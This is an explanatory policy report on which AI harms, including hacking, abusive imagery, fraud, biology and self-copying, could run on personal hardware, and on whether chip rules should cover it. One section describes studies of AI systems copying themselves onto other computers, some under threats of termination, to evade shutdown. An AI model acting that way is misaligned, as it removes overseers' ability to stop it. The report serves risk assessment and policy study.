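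Many of the machines were in commercial data centers, and the scan missed every computer that kept the program's default setting, which accepts requests only from the computer's owner. To see those, a regulator would have to monitor people's own computers. Ansari compares even monitoring the requests people send to hosted services with communications surveillance, and monitoring home PCs would be more intrusive.

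### What can investigators still find?

A provider may notice a crime in progress from its logs and alert the police, who can then investigate. When the model runs at home, the police need some other reason to suspect someone before they can examine that person's computer.

Investigators who have the computer may find a great deal on it. Murtuza (2026), in *Forensic Implications of Localized AI*, gave ten prompts to each of three popular programs for running local models, on both Windows and Linux, and then searched the disks. One program had saved every prompt and answer, with the times and the model's name. Another had saved every prompt typed directly into it, but none of the answers. The third left different records depending on how the user ran it, and in one mode it left no prompts on the disk. Investigators might still recover those prompts from the computer's memory if they reached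 the computer while the program was running.

The disk can also show which models the owner downloaded. One program keeps text from documents that the user gave the model, and that text may survive after the user deletes the originals. These results are close to a best case for investigators, because Murtuza assumed that they had full legal access and that the suspect was not highly skilled at hiding evidence.

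A home computer may sometimes hold more evidence than a provider would. Saved conversations stay on the disk until someone deletes them, while OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for only 30 days by default.

Crimes also leave evidence that doesn't depend on the model. The bank scam needs emails, a fake website and somewhere to send the stolen money, and the police can trace all of these. One criminal in Anthropic's report revealed the address of their own server and registered a web domain that impersonated the French national police. Both mistakes would have left the same traces if the model had run on a home PC.

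Tracing is harder when criminals use other people's machines. SentinelLABS warns that attackers can route their activity through computers that their owners have left open to the internet. The activity then appears to come from an ordinary household, and any saved prompts are on the computer of someone who may know nothing about the crime.

How much these losses matter depends on the harm. Evidence found after a fraud can help convict the criminal and sometimes recover the money. Losing the chance to notice an attack beforehand is much more serious when the harm would be too large for anyone to compensate. Sastry and colleagues would reserve chip controls for these cases.

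## Can personal hardware run a model that is dangerous at hacking?

The most expensive personal machines probably can. A Mac Studio with 512 GB of memory can hold a compressed copy of GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that Z.ai released in August 2026. In Anthropic's tests, GLM-5.3 built complete attacks on browser software almost as often as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released only to selected organizations in April because it was so good at hacking. A 128 GB desktop can hold a smaller model, GLM-5.3-Flash, but only with heavier compression, and it is unproven how much hacking ability the model keeps. It is also unclear how well models small enough for a gaming card can hack.

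### What do hacking tests measure?

Many attacks depend on a vulnerability, which is a flaw in software, and an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of the flaw. The worst exploits let the attacker run any program on the victim's computer, which is called arbitrary code execution. Testers measure how well a model finds flaws, how well it turns a known flaw into an exploit, and how far it gets through a simulated network.

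A model can get better at building exploits without getting better at finding flaws. Semgrep, a company that sells tools for finding flaws, tested models on a common type of web flaw that gives users access to other people's data. According to Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results at a fraction of the cost*, GLM-5.3 found 14 percent of the flaws, while its predecessor, GLM-5.2, found 16 percent. Yet GLM-5.3 scored more than twice as high as GLM-5.2 on a leading test of building exploits.

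### How far behind are open-weight models?

In July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compares open-weight and closed-weight models. Part of the comparison used 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding flaws. The 18 easiest suited someone with a technical background but little security experience, and the eight hardest called for an expert with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

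GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek's V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. CAISI, the US government's testing center, also judged GLM-5.2 to be similar to Opus 4.6 at hacking.

AISI also had the models attack a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model made ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled, which put it level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. V4-Pro did worse. AISI gives this test less weight because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it can't keep a long plan going.

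Together, the two tests put the lag at 4 to 7 months. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The new figure may be slightly too high, because AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance. But the simulated networks had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run company would be a harder target.

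The best evidence that open models were still well behind came later that month, when AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. They used ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon benchmark built on 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs websites' code (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20. On ExploitBench's score that includes partial progress, Kimi K3 got 32 percent and GLM-5.2 got 24 percent. The leading US models averaged 76 percent, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

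Kimi K3 did better on the simulated network. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best US models. It completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it six and seven times. UK AISI and CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in.

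The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* cites the 0-out-of-41 result as a sign that alarm over open models may exceed the threat. That was a fair reading of the models available in July, but GLM-5.3 came out a month later.

### What changed with GLM-5.3?

Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 54.4 percent on ExploitBench. Claude Mythos 5 scored 78.0 percent and GPT-5.6 Sol 76.5 percent. According to the model's Hugging Face page, *GLM-5.3*, Z.ai counted everything the model achieved in any of three revisions of each task, so the model would probably score lower with a single try.

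Z.ai made GLM-5.3 by further training GLM-5.2, its June model, without changing the size or design, so the new model needs the same amount of memory. The ExploitBench score more than doubled in about two months. Anyone whose desktop could hold GLM-5.2 could get the improvement by downloading a new file. Z.ai had rewarded the model for finding flaws, but the model's skill at exploiting them grew more than the company intended.

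Anthropic published its own tests on September 29. Fasano and colleagues concluded that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, can build sophisticated exploits without human help. Blanco (2026), in *GLM-5.3*, gives the main results:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Complete exploits in 410 ExploitBench attempts | 50 | 56 |
| Attempts that took full control of a program, on 100 tasks from an internal benchmark | 4 percent | 6 percent |

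The gap on ExploitBench is small enough to be due to chance. On the internal benchmark, Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 never took full control. But by then Anthropic had released the stronger Mythos 5, so Mythos Preview was no longer the frontier. Blanco reports that in September CAISI judged GLM-5.3 to be about four months behind the best US models and the most capable open-weight model at hacking so far.

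Anthropic also had a human expert work with GLM-5.3 for a day. With less than an hour of the expert's attention, the model found several previously unknown flaws in a popular browser and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. Anthropic says it reported the flaws to the browser's developer. This was one trial with an expert, so it doesn't show what a beginner could do.

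The security company Irregular tested the officially released weights of GLM-5.3 on 13 simulated attacks based on real incidents. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the model completed three of them at least once and refused none. Irregular had not seen a better result from an open-weight model. Closed models had begun to show similar abilities in December 2025, with GPT-5.2.

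Irregular also found that in about 80 percent of the successful runs it examined, GLM-5.3 had drawn on code it remembered from training. The remembered code sometimes gave the model an early clue and sometimes only supported an answer it had already reached. Tests of whether a model can find flaws in public software may therefore overstate how well it would do on software it has never seen. Memory can't fully explain the browser trial, though, because nobody had publicly identified those flaws.

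Anthropic competes with Z.ai, so it stands to gain from restrictions on open models, but some of its critics have commercial interests too. *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk as Open-Model Fight Escalates* (2026) describes a dispute between Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and NVIDIA's Jensen Huang. Huang wants the United States to develop more open models, and NVIDIA sells the chips that run them.

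The claim that GLM-5.3 is good at hacking doesn't depend on Anthropic, because CAISI, Irregular and Japan's AI Safety Institute tested the model separately. The Japanese institute found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at writing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026). Anthropic's judgement that the release significantly helps criminals is harder to check. Its finding that GLM-5.3's safeguards are easy to bypass comes from a simulation that didn't run any code, so it measures the model's willingness to help, not whether the attacks would have worked.

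### Which personal machines can hold these models?

No single desktop in the shops can hold GLM-5.2 or GLM-5.3 uncompressed. The table shows the smallest personal machines that can hold compressed versions.

| Model | Evidence of hacking ability | Personal machine |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 24 percent on ExploitBench; step 11 of 32 on the simulated network | 512 GB Mac Studio at 4 bits, or 256 GB at 2 bits |
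| GLM-5.3 | 54 percent on ExploitBench; 50 complete exploits in 410 attempts | Same as GLM-5.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | One reliable Chrome exploit | 256 GB Mac Studio at 4 bits, or a 128 GB desktop at 3 bits |
| Models of up to 40 billion parameters | Not established | One gaming card |

The result for GLM-5.3-Flash matters most for ordinary buyers, because a 128 GB desktop costs less than $5,000, but it is also the least well documented. Le Fil IA's *Anthropic affirme que GLM-5.3, le modèle open-weight de Zhipu, égale presque Claude* (2026), an AI-written summary of an article in The Decoder, says that in Anthropic's tests Flash built a reliable attack on Chrome for $20.40 at Z.ai's hosted prices. Blanco gives the same cost for an exploit but doesn't name Flash, and adds that the flaw was already public. If both accounts are right, Flash can turn a published flaw into a working attack with fewer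 than half of GLM-5.3's parameters.

It is unproven that the version on a 128 GB desktop could do the same. Irregular tested the official weights, and AISI accessed the models through hosting companies, so their results don't show what a version compressed to 3 bits can do. The 3-bit version of Flash handled ordinary programming problems well, but building an exploit takes much longer and leaves little room for error.

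Even a large loss of reliability might slow an attacker down without stopping them. Suppose a model has a 12 percent chance of building an exploit on each attempt, roughly GLM-5.3's average in Anthropic's test, and that the attempts are independent:

- Chance of at least one success in ten attempts: 1 − 0.88¹⁰ ≈ 72 percent.
- The same chance if compression halves the success rate to 6 percent: 1 − 0.94¹⁰ ≈ 46 percent.

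In practice, a model may fail every time on some flaws, so repeated attempts would help less than this. They also suit only the work that can be done in private, such as building an exploit, because every failure on a live network may alert its defenders.

The attempts would also be slow. A DGX Spark writes about 15 tokens per second with Flash, so it would take about 46 hours to write the 2.5 million tokens that AISI allowed for each short task. A real attempt would usually be quicker, because the model reads many of those tokens rather than writing them. An attacker with a particular target might be willing to wait.

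For models that fit on a gaming card, hacking ability can only be estimated from general ability, which trails the frontier by about a year. If hacking ability spreads at the same rate, a gaming card would be able to run a model at the level of Mythos Preview in about April 2027. It could take longer, since small models get stuck more often on long tasks. They also store less knowledge, which would be a disadvantage if larger models succeed partly by remembering code. But further training can quickly improve hacking ability without making a model bigger, as it did with GLM-5.3.

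### Have attackers used local models?

It has not been established whether anyone has carried out a serious attack with a model running on their own machine. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reports that in August, researchers at the security company Dream found that attackers had used open-source AI agents against Taiwan's government. Axios doesn't say which model the agents used or where it ran.

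Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, argued on October 6 that the warnings about GLM-5.3 had not come true. As Blanco reports, more than a month had passed since Z.ai released the weights, and nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model. Lambert thought that even if Mythos had leaked, there would have been more incidents but the world would probably have coped. He noted that public reports link most known AI-assisted attacks to closed models. He acknowledged that he had a lot to learn about cybersecurity and that a real answer would take years.

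Three weeks later, Lambert (2026) was less sure. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, he describes October's rush of critical vulnerabilities as the moment when the cyber risks of AI started to materialize. One of the vulnerabilities, PHP2Shell, affected a programming language behind much of the web. But closed models such as Mythos Preview also find flaws, so the rush of disclosures is not evidence against open models in particular.

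The small number of known cases is weak evidence that attackers aren't using local models, because no provider sees what those models do. The victim sees only the attack, which may look like the work of a skilled person.

Attackers have less reason to buy hardware than the test results might suggest. For the $4,699 price of a DGX Spark, someone could buy about 230 exploits at $20.40 each on a hosted service. But the hardware offers privacy and a model that no company can cut off. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, thinks privacy could matter a great deal to organized criminals. He argues that no single task holds most of them back, and that private AI agents could help with many tasks at once. A few people could then supervise teams of agents as they break into networks and spread through them. Anthropic has documented criminals and spies working in a similar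 way with Claude.

### How much do the same models help defenders?

Defenders can use any open-weight model that attackers can. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them serious, including some in the Linux operating system. It also offers to scan open-source projects for flaws. In Semgrep's test, GLM-5.3 performed about as well overall as Claude Opus 4.8 and cost $0.15 per confirmed flaw, compared with $1.04 for Opus. Open-weight models can also help when a closed model refuses legitimate security work, as Hugging Face found while investigating a breach.

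The lag between closed and open models gives defenders some extra time. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to trusted organizations first, and they used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. But they had only about four months before Z.ai released a model with similar abilities. After a flaw is found, someone still has to write a patch, and everyone who uses the software has to install it. An exploit for a published flaw, like the one that reportedly cost $20.40, works only against people who haven't installed the patch.

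A column in Lawfare concludes that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone has a model as capable as Mythos 5 on their desk. It calls the effort to keep such models from bad actors unwinnable, and recommends putting less emphasis on guardrails and export bans and more on securing government and private systems. Large software companies are well placed to secure their systems. Small organizations with few security staff will probably take longest, and Kimi K3 could already attack networks like theirs in July.

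## What other serious harms could run on personal hardware?

People can use AI on an ordinary laptop to make sexual images of others without their consent or to commit fraud by impersonation. Laws on conduct provide nearly all the protection against both, because a hardware rule that reached them would have to cover almost every computer in use. Self-copying AI systems and AI help with biological weapons could be far more destructive, but the evidence that either could come from a home computer is much weaker.

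### Sexual images

People already use home computers to make sexual images of children and of adults who haven't consented. The models involved can be small enough to fit on many laptops. The first version of Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator from 2022, has about a billion parameters, which take up roughly 2 GB at 16 bits each.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a UK organization that finds child abuse images online and gets them removed, publishes the most detailed figures. Its *Harm without limits* (2026) counts 3,443 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026) gives 6,310 still images in the first half of 2026 and 4,512 in all of 2025, a 2.8-fold increase in the monthly rate. The IWF can only count what it finds, and the totals don't separate images made at home from those made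 on a hosted service.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) reports that open models remain offenders' "tool of choice". Its analysts have seen members of their forums warn each other off hosted services such as xAI's Grok Imagine, and some forums ban anyone who tries to use them. Members worry about surveillance, stored data and being traced. CARE's *Open source AI is being used by paedophiles* (2023) reports that Dan Sexton, the IWF's technology chief, already believed offenders were downloading open-source software, running it on their own computers and modifying it.

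Offenders also customize models. According to the IWF, this can be done in minutes on a consumer laptop, and the resulting files are small, easy to share and usable offline. Its analysts found 202 custom models on one dark-web forum in December 2025, some built to reproduce the likeness of known victims. Home machines can't train a frontier model, which is the usual argument for exempting them, but these offenders don't need one.

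Offenders build models from photographs of real child sexual abuse, so survivors see new images of themselves years later. This is one reason the IWF rejects the claim that synthetic images are harmless because no child was present. Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff (2025) argue in *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that the material may also lower some people's inhibitions against offending. They list the anonymity of locally run models among the circumstances that could contribute.

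Children are also reporting fake sexual images of themselves. According to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*, a UK removal service received 420 such reports in the first half of 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025. Some of those images may have been made with ordinary photo editing.

### Laws against the tools and the images

In the UK, section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it a crime to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" designed for creating child abuse images, with a maximum sentence of five years. A "thing" includes a program or information in electronic form, so a model customized for this purpose would count, even on a home PC. In July, the official text still listed section 72 as not in force.

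The law is narrower for "nudification" tools, which produce fake nude pictures of real people. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since June 29, 2026, makes it an offence to make or supply such a tool, punishable by up to three years in prison. It does not criminalise possession, and developers have a defence if they took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent. In October the Home Office published guidance for police, *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

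Using such a tool on someone without their consent is a crime, whether it runs on a gaming PC at home or on a website. *New Law Criminalises Deepfake Creation*, a guide from the law firm Olliers, explains that intentionally creating a sexual deepfake without consent has been an offence since February 6, 2026.

The EU's ban began to apply on December 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). The text, which Jarovsky (2026) quotes in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, forbids selling, deploying or using an AI system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without explicit consent, or that makes child abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, adds that providers must build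 in adequate safeguards before they offer a system in the EU.

The EU ban will probably affect companies much more than people at home. Its wording covers use, but the AI Act exempts purely personal activity from the duties it places on users, and the fines are designed for businesses. National criminal law has to cover individuals. When the IWF wrote in March, EU institutions were still negotiating a directive that would require every member state to criminalize models built to produce child abuse images.

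The United States has a larger gap. The IWF found no federal law that explicitly bans such models, although prosecutors can charge people who produce the images. A district court has ruled that the Constitution may protect purely private possession of AI-generated material.

In 2024, networks on the messaging app Telegram spread thousands of sexual deepfakes across more than 200 schools, universities and other institutions in South Korea. The country responded by making it a crime to possess or view them. More than 80 percent of the people arrested were teenagers, who are unlikely to have needed special hardware.

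Extending chip rules to consumer machines would add almost nothing to these laws. No limit on speed or memory can separate a computer that makes abusive images from one that edits holiday photos. Police have trouble finding offenders who never share what they make, but registering everyone's laptop wouldn't show them which ones to search. A narrower power is more useful. Under the UK Act, Border Force officers can make a traveller unlock a device if they reasonably suspect that it holds child abuse images, according to the *Crime and Policing Act 2026 child sexual abuse material factsheet*.

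The IWF wants governments to require developers to build models that can't produce the material. In *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026), the IWF's head of policy, Hannah Swirsky, says this is the companies' responsibility. Such a duty would apply to developers before they release a model, for example when they choose training data, and would not cover hardware.

### Fraud and impersonation

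A scammer with a laptop can produce convincing text, voices and video. Even a model small enough to run on a phone can write the text, since faking a plausible message from a bank doesn't require expert knowledge.

Voice cloning needs similarly little computing power. Chatterbox, an open-weight model that the US company Resemble AI released in 2025, has about 500 million parameters and imitates a voice from a short recording. Alibaba's Qwen3-TTS, from January 2026, has versions with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters, and the larger one takes up about 3.4 GB at 16 bits per parameter. Deep-Live-Cam, an open-source program, can replace a user's face with someone else's during a video call, using a single photograph of that person. It works best on a laptop with a gaming graphics chip.

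Chatterbox also shows that a built-in safeguard can do little on a machine the user controls. Its software adds an inaudible watermark to everything it generates so that others can identify the audio as synthetic. But the code is public, so a user with modest programming skills can delete that step.

It isn't clear how many frauds involve local tools. Victims usually can't tell what software produced a voice, and Anthropic has reported that criminals also use its hosted models for fraud. Without local tools, many scammers could switch to a hosted voice service or go back to writing their own scripts.

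Covering consumer hardware would therefore do even less against fraud than against abusive images, which offenders prefer to make offline. A fraudster still has to reach a victim and receive the money, and banks, phone companies and police can intervene at both points. Fraud was illegal before voice cloning existed, and a bank can call a customer back to confirm an unusual payment without knowing which computer the scammer used.

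### Biology

In biology, the worry is that a model could help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen. Whether any model seems able to do this depends on how researchers measure the help. Written tests have produced much more alarming results than laboratory tests.

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices eight sets of biology tasks to do on a computer. Those who could use language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet (margin of error 2.63 to 6.87). Four of the sets also had results from experts using only the internet, and the novices with language models beat the experts on three. The models often did better alone than the novices did with them, so a more skilled user could have got more out of them.

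Nobody in that study had to handle cells or equipment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomized trial that put 153 novices in a real laboratory, where earlier studies of this kind had at most ten participants. One group could use leading models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. About 5 percent of the AI group and 7 percent of the internet group completed the core series of tasks, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks. Pooling the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the uncertainty was wide enough to include no benefit.

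Written questions leave out much of what makes laboratory work hard, such as noticing that a culture looks wrong, so the laboratory trial is the better guide to what a novice could do. But the trial tested models that are now more than a year old, and the best models that run on a single gaming card have roughly caught up with them on general tests. If biology follows the same pattern, a novice with a gaming PC today would get about as much help as the participants did, which wasn't much. It may be even less, because small models store fewer facts. The trial doesn't show how much the stronger models of late 2026 would help.

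Neither study measured the help that people get from a compressed model on their own machine. The evaluations of open-weight models rely on questions:

| Model | Parameters | What the test measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b (August 2025) | 117 billion | Biology skills after OpenAI deliberately trained the model for misuse | Below OpenAI's closed model o3; at most slightly ahead of other open-weight models |
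| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | about 750 billion | Willingness to answer sensitive questions, and the amount of detail | More answers and more detail than US models; fewer answers than other Chinese models |

A 128 GB desktop can hold the OpenAI model, which takes about 63 GB at 4 bits, but not GLM-5.2. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 at 8 bits on data-center chips and checked only whether it complied and how much detail it gave, not whether the answers were correct. Publicly known tricks for bypassing its refusals often made the answers less detailed.

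*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar approach at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Its biology tests cover finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, knowledge of hazards, and refusals. The tests are useful for comparing models, but a high score doesn't mean a beginner could carry out the work with the model's help.

Specialized biology models are often much smaller than chatbots. The protein model AlphaFold 2 has fewer than 100 million parameters, although the full reference databases it searches take up more than 2 terabytes of disk space. Evo 2, the Arc Institute's DNA model, has a 7-billion-parameter version that takes up 14 GB at 16 bits, small enough to fit on a gaming graphics card. The 40-billion-parameter version takes up 80 GB, and its developers designed it for data-center chips. These tools mainly help people who already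 understand the biology, and someone still has to turn their output into laboratory work.

A rule on large-memory desktops would have some effect, since it could keep a model like GLM-5.2 off most home machines. But it wouldn't affect the specialized models, and people could still use such a model through hosting companies or run smaller successors. Laws on conduct aren't enough by themselves either, because punishment after an epidemic comes too late. Controls before release and at suppliers are more promising. Before release, a developer can test a model or remove dangerous material from its training data. Companies that make DNA to order can check what a customer is asking for, whichever computer the customer used to design it.

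### Could an AI system copy itself onto home computers?

People can normally stop an AI system by shutting down the machines it runs on. Some researchers worry that a system could get around this by copying itself to other computers. It would need access to its own weights and to another computer with enough memory, which it might rent or break into. It would then have to install the software, start the copy and keep it running without anyone noticing.

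Researchers have tested parts of this process separately. In 2025, a team at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that 11 of the 32 AI systems it tested could start a separate working copy of themselves without human help. The smallest of the 11 had 14 billion parameters, small enough to fit on a gaming graphics card. But the team had given the systems their own weights and the tools to run them, so they didn't have to get past any security.

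AISI's RepliBench, also from 2025, covers more of the steps. The best model in the original tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, succeeded at least half the time on 15 of 20 groups of tasks when it had ten attempts at each. It did so on 9 of 20 when given the hardest versions. Models could rent cloud computers and steal weights from simple systems, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running.

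Both studies are old by the standards of AI, and models have become much better at hacking since then. Liu and colleagues define success more strictly, as putting "a complete, functional replica" on other machines without supervision. Their 2026 tests added a scenario in which the model faces repeated threats of termination. The open-weight models they selected range from 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, which shows how much memory a copy would need:

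| Open-weight model | Parameters | Weights at 4 bits | A personal machine that could hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 27 billion | 15 GB | 24 GB gaming card |
| Seed-OSS-36B | 36 billion | 19 GB | 32 GB gaming card |
| Hunyuan-A13B | 80 billion | 43 GB | 96 GB Mac Studio |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 230 billion | 124 GB | AMD desktop with 192 GB |
| GLM-4.7 | 358 billion | 193 GB | 256 GB Mac Studio |
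| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 540 GB | Two linked 512 GB Mac Studios |

Only small models could therefore spread to millions of ordinary PCs, and they are also the most likely to get stuck on a long task. A large model would need one of the few home machines with hundreds of gigabytes of memory, and the owner would probably notice that most of that memory was in use.

Moving the file would be a smaller obstacle. Uploading the 4-bit version of GLM-5.2 (476 GB) over a home connection at 60 megabits per second would take about 18 hours. Gemma 3 27B would take about half an hour. An open-weight model might not need to upload anything, because the new machine could download the weights from a model hub. A closed model would first have to get its weights out of its developer's data center.

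A large model could also spread itself over several PCs, but it would run very slowly. GLM-5.2 at 4 bits would need at least 15 gaming cards with 32 GB each, and every token would have to pass through all of them in turn. If each step over the internet took 50 milliseconds:

- Time per token: 15 × 0.05 = 0.75 seconds.
- Time for a task of 10,000 tokens: 7,500 seconds, or about two hours.

The copy would also stop whenever one of the 15 owners switched off their PC, unless it kept spares.

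Limited memory won't keep capable models off ordinary machines indefinitely, because small models keep catching up with larger ones. But tests so far don't show whether a small model with the general ability of today's best could survive on its own.

Covering consumer hardware would do little to stop self-copying. A hijacked PC has a lawful owner, so its licence or registration would look in order. A remote off-switch in every chip could in theory stop the copies, but an AI system that could break into thousands of computers might be able to take control of the switch too. Identity checks at cloud companies look more useful. They were among the obstacles that stopped models in AISI's tests, and data centers are where a large model would find enough memory. Laws on conduct can punish a person who deliberately releases such a system, but they can't deter the system itself.

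## Does it matter that a home machine does far less work than a data center?

It matters for attacks that take a lot of work, and much less for attacks that need to succeed only once. Supporters of the exemption say that dangerous abilities reach personal hardware late and on a small scale. By then, companies with data centers have already faced the danger and had time to prepare, and they can run many more copies of a better model. This head start is real, but it protects people only if someone uses it. In software security, maintainers are known to have fixed only about an eighth of the flaws that Anthropic has reported to them.

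### Why large spenders meet new dangers first

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) explains why the biggest companies should stay ahead even as AI gets cheaper. Cheaper chips and better algorithms cut the cost of training a model to recognize pictures with 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021.

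Such improvements have two effects:

- Access effect: a given level of performance costs less to reach, so more people can reach it.
- Performance effect: a given budget buys better performance, so the largest spenders move ahead as well.

If a model must reach a certain level of capability before it can build exploits, a company with a huge budget will get there first, a smaller company later and an individual last. By the time an individual has such a model, the large company has a better one, which it can use for defense. Large companies have also raised their budgets faster than anyone else, which widens their lead. Pilz and colleagues conclude that governments can address the most severe risks by overseeing large spenders, "at least for a time".

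The lead shrinks when performance on a task nears its maximum. Software could read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy by the early 2000s, so the leaders had little left to gain and everyone else caught up. A lead may also help little in fields that favor the attacker. Pilz and colleagues give the example of a very capable protein model that can't easily find a cure for a toxin designed with a weaker model.

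Their basic theory assumes that people can use only the models they train themselves, but they acknowledge that releasing weights removes this barrier. The ImageNet figures imply that the cost of training fell by a factor of about 3.8 a year. GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million to train, so at that rate someone with $1,000 would have to wait almost nine years to train its equal. Someone who downloads a model pays nothing for its training. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the frontier by an average of four months this year, and those that fit on a gaming card trail by about a year. How far home users lag behind the frontier therefore depends mostly on which models a few developers release and how well they can shrink them.

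### When does a head start help?

AISI describes the lag as preparation time for people who defend computer networks. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports AISI's February estimate that the length of hacking task frontier models could complete with 80 percent reliability had been doubling every 4.7 months. At that pace, a lag of 4 to 7 months means the best closed models can handle tasks 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the best open-weight models can. For a model on a gaming card, a one-year lag would make the difference almost sixfold.

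A better model helps defenders only if they can act on its findings. A small water utility may have equipment that nobody has updated for years, and a weak model can exploit an old flaw as well as a strong model can.

Defenders also have to be thorough. Suppose a company has 100 flaws, any one of which would let an attacker in. Its staff fix 95 before a capable model reaches home machines, and the attacker has a 20 percent chance of finding each of the other five:

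1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 percent chance of getting in.

The odds can favor the defender once the attacker is inside. Taking over AISI's simulated company network requires 32 steps. In a real network with good monitoring, an attacker with a 95 percent chance of going unnoticed at each step would complete all 32 unnoticed only 19 percent of the time (0.95³²). A head start is therefore more useful to organizations that monitor their networks than to those that rely on keeping attackers out.

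### How much can one desktop do?

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, cites an estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that the chips used to train a frontier model can then run millions of copies of it. A desktop can run one copy, or a few at reduced speed.

Take a Mac Studio with an M5 Max chip, running the 3-bit version of GLM-5.3-Flash. Its memory speed allows at most 91 tokens per second. A DGX Spark reaches about 38 percent of its own maximum with this version, and the same share would give the Mac about 35 tokens per second. AISI allowed each attempt on its simulated network up to 100 million tokens. If the Mac had to write them all:

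100 million ÷ 35 ≈ 2.9 million seconds, or 33 days.

But an AI agent reads much more than it writes, because the software typically resends the task history at every step. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, a study of eight frontier models on programming tasks, found that input accounted for most of the cost. Computers read tokens faster than they write them, and can often keep the results of earlier reading in memory and reuse them.

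Suppose that 99 million of the 100 million tokens are input, and the machine can reuse its earlier work for nine tenths of those. One DGX Spark read a long document at about 130 tokens per second in Morishige's tests. At that speed:

- Writing 1 million tokens at 35 per second takes about 8 hours.
- Reading 9.9 million new tokens at 130 per second takes about 21 hours.

The attempt would take 29 hours instead of 33 days. The reading would take less than two hours at the speed of two linked DGX Sparks, which read about 1,450 tokens per second. These figures are rough, since the study found that one run of a task can use up to 30 times as many tokens as another run of the same task.

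One desktop could therefore make five or six long attempts a week. That seriously limits someone who wants to search thousands of programs for flaws or attack hundreds of companies at once, but hardly affects someone with a single target. It also does little to limit fraud, since the same desktop could write about 11,000 scam emails of 200 words each a day.

Attackers who don't insist on privacy can avoid the wait on a home machine by using a hosted service, where AISI estimates that a 100-million-token attempt with GLM-5.2 costs about $46.

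### What would a thousand machines change?

A thousand such desktops could write 3 billion tokens a day, or 100 million in 48 minutes. Someone might pool them with their owners' consent or break into them. SentinelLABS found more than 100 times as many machines running local models and reachable from the public internet. Ord points out that inference is much easier than training to spread over many locations.

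A thousand copies of a model are no cleverer than one, though, and most hijacked PCs could hold only a small model. The extra machines help most when a task consists of separate attempts and a computer can check the results. Suppose a small model builds a working exploit once in every 1,000 attempts, and each attempt takes a day. One machine would need almost three years on average. A thousand machines would have a good chance of succeeding on the first day:

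1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

They would help much less with a break-in where each step depends on the one before, or with biology, where someone has to test each idea in a laboratory.

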